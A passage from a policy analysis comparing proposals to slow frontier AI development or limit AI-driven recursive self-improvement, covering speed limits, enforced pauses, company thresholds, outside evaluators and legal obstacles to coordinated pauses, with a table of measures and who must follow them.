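The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has proposed the opposite rule. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he says the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard argues that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rule would weaken feedback within the leading company but strengthen it between companies. It would probably do more to prevent one company from dominating than to slow AI down, which suits Howard, who doesn't want to slow it.

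### What the proposals would change

The best-known proposals mainly concern the pace of AI development. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a statement signed by AI company employees in July asked for the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

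Ord's list of restrictions includes speed limits on how much capability may rise each month and enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels. If loop strength were above 1, a company under a speed limit would have to hold back more and more to stay within it, and whatever it held back could arrive in a rush when the limit ended. Enforced pauses would give people time to examine each model before it helped to build the next, provided the rules covered unreleased models.

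Many rules concern the release of models, so they could miss the feedback almost entirely, because a company that kept its best model to itself could still use it to build a better one. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model, after tests that include its ability to automate AI research. Musk has suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even if research doesn't slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a compulsory temporary pause on improving models, which would also cover those used only inside a company.

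Fewer proposals directly target the feedback. Ord mentions keeping meaningful human control and banning certain approaches to self-improvement. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Institute for Security and Technology), Jackson considers how to tell such self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Such criteria could apply to how a company organises its research, whatever the capability of its models. This fits Burtsev's finding that loop strength can exceed 1 at any level of capability.

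The thresholds AI companies set for automated research depend on the companies' own judgement. Anthropic's policy requires extra safeguards when a model reaches specified levels of capability and risk, but Anthropic writes the policy and holds most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

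The table shows what each measure acts on and who has to follow it.

| Measure | What it acts on | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on chip exports | Pace, mainly in China | Exporters, by law |
| Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois | Neither pace nor feedback | AI developers, by law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Neither directly | Companies that signed, voluntarily |
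| Evaluators working inside companies | Neither, but they could check limits on both | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise |
| Thresholds for automated research | Safeguards | Each company, under its own policy |
| 14-day wait before a model improves later ones | Feedback, through cycle length | Anthropic, under its own policy |
| Monthly speed limits and enforced pauses | Pace | Nobody yet |
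| Limits on full self-improvement | Feedback | Nobody yet |
| Criteria from the Institute for Security and Technology | Feedback | Nobody |

No law in the table limits how fast an American company may improve its models or how much of that work it may leave to AI. The White House Accord moves towards more outside scrutiny. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but these promises don't include slowing down.

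Companies can also do less than they voluntarily committed to. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the decision to let evaluators in but finds that they have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic, which is calling for restraint, is currently winning the race. If all companies slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay in front, so it would give up less than its rivals.

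Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American competition law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, since its purpose is to stop rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. A government order would avoid this problem, because companies would not have to agree on anything, and none would have to slow down while its American rivals continued at full speed. The order would not bind developers in China, so much would depend on how large a lead the American companies had and how much of it they were willing to give up for safety.
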